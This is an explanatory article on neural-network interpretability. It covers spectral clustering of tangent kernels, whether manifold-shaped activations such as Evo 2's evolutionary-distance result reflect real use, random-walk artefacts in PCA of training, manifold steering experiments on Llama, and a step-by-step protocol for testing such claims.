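PCCA+ depends heavily on the gap between eigenvalues. *Computing reaction rates in bio-molecular systems using discrete macro-states* (2013) warns that the groups are hard to identify without a clear gap, and that the eigenvectors can be unreliable if many eigenvalues are very close to 1. Both problems can arise with activations. Bongartz found no clear gap for the roles in Llama, and a very narrow kernel puts nearly all the eigenvalues close to 1, even for pure noise.

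The method also assumes that the data have corners. Suppose a diffusion map arranges the twelve months in a circle, and we ask for three groups. The corner search could pick January, May and September. March lies outside the triangle they form, and its memberships are 0.67 in January's group, 0.67 in May's and −0.33 in September's. The full method adjusts the corners to avoid negative memberships, but even with the smallest triangle that contains the whole circle, no month has a membership above 0.67. If few points have a membership near 1, the data probably don't form groups, and a continuous coordinate would describe them better.

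### A proposal to group the tangent kernel

*Fruit of Preterition* proposes applying PCCA+ to the tangent kernel. The method would turn the kernel into a random walk, as in a diffusion map, use the spectral gap to choose the number of groups, and then find soft groups of inputs or weights. The proposal has not been tested in experiments, and its author notes at the end that it was "Written with Claude", Anthropic's language model.

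The author expects inputs to form clearer groups than weights, because a weight may have different roles on different inputs. Suppose the output responds to weights 1 and 2 on images of the digit 3, and to weights 1 and 3 on images of the digit 8. JᵀJ sums over all the images, so weight 1 links weights 2 and 3, even though the output never responds to both on the same image. The author suggests first grouping the inputs using JJᵀ, then computing a separate JᵀJ for each group of inputs and looking for groups of weights in each. Weights that group together for every group of inputs would belong to circuits that the network always uses, and the rest to circuits specific to certain groups of inputs.

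The post proposes a test of this idea: the separate matrices should have cleaner gaps than the combined one. A fair test would also need random groups of inputs of the same size as a control. With fewer inputs, JᵀJ has fewer non-zero eigenvalues, so its spectrum can look cleaner even if the inputs have nothing in common.

The tangent kernel can't be used directly as a random walk's transition probabilities, because dot products between gradients can be negative. One option in the post is to use the absolute value of the cosine, which treats two inputs as identical if every weight change that raises the output on one lowers it on the other. In the cat network, the gradients for the last two weights are (10, 1) for a bright cat and (−10, −1) for a dark photograph of something else. Their cosine is −1, so their similarity becomes 1. The other pairs of different photographs have a similarity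 of 0.98. The brightness and cat patterns then both have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the walk loses both variables, including the one that determines the output.

The eigenvalue gap in the walk may also differ from the gap in the original kernel. For P, Q and R, the kernel's eigenvalues are 5, 1 and 0, which might suggest one main pattern. After taking cosines and dividing by the row sums, they are 1, 1 and 0, because P and R form one isolated group and Q another. As the post notes, this step breaks the exact match between the eigenvalues for inputs and weights. According to the post, the leading gap should remain mostly intact, but that also needs testing.

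PCCA+ assumes a reversible walk, so grouping by predicted future would require a different method. For example, a walker that always goes from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 has two complex eigenvalues, and the corresponding eigenvectors don't give real-valued coordinates. The post suggests GenPCCA, a generalisation of PCCA+. *Computing the minimal rebinding effect for non-reversible processes* (2020) explains that GenPCCA replaces the eigenvectors with real Schur vectors, which are perpendicular to one another and span the same leading subspace, and then computes memberships in the same way. The post lists several directional processes it could be applied to, including activations passing from layer to layer and the steps of training, but leaves open which would produce the most useful groups.

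## Testing whether the network uses the variable

A clean shape in the activations, such as a circle of months or a curve of years, makes it tempting to conclude that the network computes with that variable. The conclusion depends on five separate claims:

1. The shape belongs to the activations and not to the method that drew it.
2. Position on the shape corresponds to the variable we have in mind, and not to something that happens to vary with it.
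3. Training produced the shape, which wasn't already there in the inputs.
4. Later layers respond to position on the shape, so changing the position changes the output.
5. They respond to it as that variable. Moving an activation vector from March's place to April's should have the same effect as changing March to April, and no other effect.

A picture of the shape can support at most the first two claims. In the cat network, for example, both claims are true of the brightness pattern, but the fourth is false because the output doesn't depend on brightness.

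### Structure inherited from the inputs

Evo 2 is a language model trained to predict the next letter of a genome. Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, compared Evo 2's activations for more than 2,400 species of bacteria with a published evolutionary tree. It reported that the activations lie on a curved manifold, and that distances along the manifold correspond to evolutionary distances, measured by adding up the lengths of the branches that connect two species on the tree.

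Critics of this result objected that related species have similar DNA, and that any reasonable model gives similar activations to similar inputs. We could therefore read evolutionary distance from the activations even if the model did not use it.

The model has to do little to represent evolutionary distances, as we can see in a toy version of evolution where the only possible change is replacing one letter with another. We can describe each genome by a list with four numbers per position, 1 for the letter found there and 0 for the other three. If two genomes differ at m positions, the squared distance between their lists is exactly 2m. As long as few positions change more than once, m is proportional to the evolutionary distance. These lists therefore contain the evolutionary distances without any training.

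Finding the distances in a low-dimensional projection adds little evidence that the network uses them, because even a random projection roughly preserves distances. If we project onto k random directions and rescale, squared distances stay the same on average, with a typical relative error of √(2/k). Suppose genome A differs from B at 1,000 positions and from C at 5,000, which gives squared distances of 2,000 and 10,000. With 100 directions, the typical error is 14%, so the projected values would be about 2,000 ± 280 and 10,000 ± 1,400. B is still clearly the closer relative, even though random directions carry no information about what the model computes.

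Goodfire tried to separate evolutionary relatedness from sequence similarity. The critics answered that its averaging would still preserve genome-wide statistics, such as the frequencies of short letter combinations, which related species also tend to share. An independent attempt to repeat the analysis produced a correlation of 0.50 with evolutionary distance in the flat subspace where Goodfire had reported 0.98, though imperfect tuning may explain some of the difference.

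Defenders of the result replied that the manifold is compact and detectable, which is some evidence that the model uses it. The critics agreed but considered the evidence weak, because they would expect to find the manifold either way. Suppose we would find the manifold 95% of the time if the model used the variable and 80% of the time if it didn't. Finding it would raise a 50% probability of use to only 54%, while failing to find it would lower the probability to 20%. Searching for shapes is therefore better for ruling out that the model uses a variable than for confirming that it does.

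The number of dimensions could provide stronger evidence. If the distances fit into far fewer dimensions than a random projection of the raw inputs would need, the similarity of the inputs can't fully explain the shape. The critics doubted that anyone had made this comparison for Evo 2.

### Random walks that look organised

Maps of training have a different weakness, because a path with no structure at all can look simple under PCA. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a walk in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. If there are many more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between two positions is then proportional to the number of steps between them, and in a long walk the kth principal component carries a share

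6/(π²k²)

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, or 76% for the two together. Position along the kth component is proportional to cos(πkt/n) at step t of n, so plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth parabola. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the results matched these curves closely.

Diffusion maps have the same problem. The distance between two positions depends only on the number of steps between them, so the kernel is the same as for evenly spaced points along a line, and the leading diffusion coordinates are again approximately cosines of time. For the same reason, a hidden unit that drifted at random would trace a smooth path in M-PHATE.

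Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their formula with the about 25 million weights of a ResNet-50, in stretches of 1,500 steps at the start, middle and end of training. The variances of the principal components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, especially at the end of training. They interpret this as a random walk with a strong drift. Training does have a direction, since the loss falls, but a PCA plot of one network's weights is poor evidence of any structure beyond drift.

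Random walks are less likely to explain low-dimensional structure in a study of many separate runs, because independent random walks in high dimensions move in different directions. With 100 walks from one starting point, the leading component accounts for only about 0.8% of the total variance. The first three dimensions would explain about 1.5% of the stress, so independent random walks can't account for the 76% that the *PNAS* study of image classifiers found for training images.

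But the runs in that study also shared a destination, and most shared a starting region, which alone produces some common structure. To measure how much, researchers could simulate the same number of runs, giving each the start, end and step lengths of a real run but otherwise random directions, and map them with the same distance measure. If more stress were explained in the real runs than in the simulated ones, that would show that the real runs take similar detours.

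### Moving activations along a curve

Steering tests influence directly, by altering a layer's activation vector while the network runs and observing the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* applies this to the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". For each answer, the researchers averaged the layer 28 activation vectors over the questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curves were loops for weekdays and months, and open for letters and ages.

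One experiment steered the model from Monday to Thursday by replacing the activation vector with a series of 50 points, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two averages. Along the curve, the model's answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday, while along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of the line, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

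They used Bhattacharyya distance to measure how far the steered outputs were from a second curve, fitted to the model's ordinary outputs. They also worked backwards, choosing a path along the ordinary outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. An R² of 1 would mean the activation path they found lies exactly on the original activation curve.

| Task | Distance from ordinary outputs, steering along curve | Distance from ordinary outputs, steering along straight line | R² of path found from outputs | R² of straight line |
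|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to ordinary ones. The ratios are easier to interpret than the published distances, which may be sums over the path, since an average distance of 5.21 would mean an overlap of only 0.005 with the nearest ordinary output. Path lengths along the activation curve also correlated with path lengths along the output curve at 0.89 to 0.999, compared with 0.36 to 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations.

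These results are good evidence that the activations at layer 28 influence the answer, but weaker evidence that the curvature matters. The curve was fitted to the average activation vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it's not surprising that the model gives those answers when steered along it. The straight line from Monday to Thursday misses both averages. A better control would be straight segments joining each day's average to the next. If they worked as well as the smooth curve, the experiment would show that the order of the averages matters, but not the shape of the path between them.

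The R² values probably also overstate how well the curve fits. The search for activations covered only 32 leading principal components of a layer with 4,096 units, and R² excludes any deviation outside the few directions in which the curve extends. Many different activation vectors can produce the same output, so an unrestricted search might have found a very different path.

Steering between averages can also make a network seem to use a variable that it doesn't use. Suppose 90% of the bright photographs given to the cat network show cats, but only 10% of the dark ones do. The average activation vectors are then (10, 0.8) for bright photographs and (−10, −0.8) for dark ones. Steering from the first to the second changes the output from 0.8 to −0.8, so brightness appears to control the output, although it has no effect. Steering from the average for bright photographs of cats to the average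 for dark photographs of cats would reveal the mistake, because the output would stay at 1.

An experiment with a two-dimensional variable comes closer to testing for side effects. The researchers assigned words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid, prompted the model with a random walk over the grid, and fitted a surface to the activations. Steering along one direction of the surface moved the model's predictions along one axis of the grid with little change along the other, while straight-line steering again made the predictions jump.

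The same paper also tests a small network that predicts the next frame of a video in which a car drives over hills. Its encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, which follow a curve as the car's position changes. Steering along the curve made the car move smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, while steering along a straight line made it blur and then jump to its destination. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes "voids" in activation space where the output becomes garbled, and attributes some of the jumps to the straight line crossing another part of the curve. The real evidence here is the predicted frames, because the paper's other comparison, between the activations and a probability distribution over positions, computes the probabilities from distances between activations, so the two are bound to agree.

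In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a variable that never appears in the prompt. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations formed a curve.

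They then tried to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Moving the activations halfway along the straight line towards those for 700 shifted the mean but greatly increased the spread. Moving them along the curve shifted the mean and kept the spread near 100. An independent reproduction in May 2026 confirmed both results. This is a good test of the fifth claim because it measures a side effect as well as the intended effect, but it covers only one small model and purely numerical prompts.

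Leaving the normal range of activations seems to cause problems more generally. Luo and colleagues trained a generative model on a billion activation vectors from Llama models to learn what ordinary activations look like. It is a diffusion model, like those used to generate images, and is unrelated to diffusion maps. After steering in a straight line, they added noise to the activation vector and used the model to remove the noise, which brought the vector back towards the ordinary range. This made the text more fluent for the same strength of steering in tests on sentiment, personas and sparse autoencoder features. So a direction may be meaningful even if steering along it produces nonsense.

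*Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of artificial data and found that the advantage of curved over straight steering grew with the curvature. But most of these steering experiments used labels, such as the correct weekday, to fit the curve. A diffusion coordinate has no labels, so testing one requires a path learned from the activations alone, as in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026).

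### Where a feature lies and how to read it out

The direction in which the average activations for two classes differ isn't always the best direction for telling the classes apart. Suppose a layer has two units with activations (s + n, n), where s is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and n is another variable with a standard deviation of 3. The average activations for "yes" and "no" differ only on the first unit. But reading the first unit alone gives the right answer only 63% of the time, because n varies much more than s. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives s exactly, so the best readout direction is (1, −1).

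Steering along the two directions also has different effects. Adding (−2, 0), which follows the difference between the averages, changes "yes" to "no" without changing n. Adding (−1, 1) also changes s from 1 to −1, but it raises n by 1, which is a side effect if another part of the network uses n.

Sarfati and colleagues found a similar distinction in Llama. At each layer they trained a linear probe, a classifier that gives each mean its own weight vector and picks the mean with the highest score. The probe picked the correct mean out of nine 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. The weight vectors changed smoothly with the mean, but a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only on nearby values. Steering along the fixed direction between the weight vectors for 300 and 700 increased the spread of Llama's predictions. Steering along a direction that changed gradually with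 the mean kept the spread steady, but only between about 300 and 500.

The May 2026 reproduction confirmed this general picture but could not reproduce one of the numbers. Sarfati and colleagues had reported that they could accurately estimate the weight vector for a mean of 350 from the vectors for other means. The reproduction found a much poorer match, even with many variants and with the original code. An apparent drop in the probes' dimension at the last layer also disappeared with a different training algorithm, so it is at least partly a product of how the probes were trained.

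A diffusion coordinate describes where activations lie. We can compute it from an activation vector with the Nyström formula, but the next layer may use something else in that vector. Even if our calculation is perfectly accurate, it shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Similarly, we might be able to tell from a game console's memory that the player is tired, because tired players react slowly, even though the game has no variable for tiredness.

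### A test protocol

The checks below start with the cheapest. Passing one doesn't make the later ones unnecessary, because each rules out a different explanation.

1. Compute the coordinates for the raw inputs and for an untrained network with the same architecture. If the same shape appears with similar accuracy, training didn't produce it. The DNA result most needs this check.

2. Shuffle each unit's activations separately across inputs, which preserves every unit's range but destroys the relationships between units. A spectral gap that survives comes from the kernel or from a few extreme units. If the claim is that a coordinate matches a known variable, shuffle that variable's values as well and repeat the whole search, including the choice of layer and coordinate. Beating all of 99 shuffles corresponds to p = 0.01. For training trajectories, use the matched random walks instead.

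3. Train several networks from different random seeds and match their coordinates by the values they give to the same inputs. This rules out an accident of one training run. It doesn't rule out structure inherited from the data, because every seed sees the same data.

4. Repeat the calculation over a wide range of bandwidths, for instance from a sixteenth of the usual value to sixteen times it. A pattern that appears at only one setting may be an artefact of isolated points or false bridges.

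5. Compare several similarity measures, including at least one based on activations and one based on behaviour. This rules out a coordinate that depends on an arbitrary choice, such as the scale of the units. A coordinate that appears only in activations could be an intermediate variable, like the loop detector, or another brightness unit, so it needs a particularly careful intervention.

6. Test closure by predicting the coordinate's value at the next layer or checkpoint, first from its present value and then from the full activation vector. Use inputs or training runs that played no part in fitting the predictor. If the full vector predicts much better, the coordinate leaves out something that affects its own future. Sarfati and colleagues' model shows how one variable can be too few. When the numbers in the prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean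 adjusted quickly, but the spread took about 300 more numbers to recover. Anyone predicting the model's outputs during that period would need both.

7. Intervene by changing the coordinate while holding other known variables fixed, as in the comparison of bright cats with dark cats. Specify the expected change in the output beforehand, and measure side effects too. For comparison, make random changes of the same size and steer along both a straight line and a broken line. If only the intended change has the predicted effect, mere correlation is no longer a good explanation. Then do the reverse, by holding the coordinate fixed and replacing the rest of the activation vector with values from other inputs. If the output changes, the network also relies on something that the coordinate omits.
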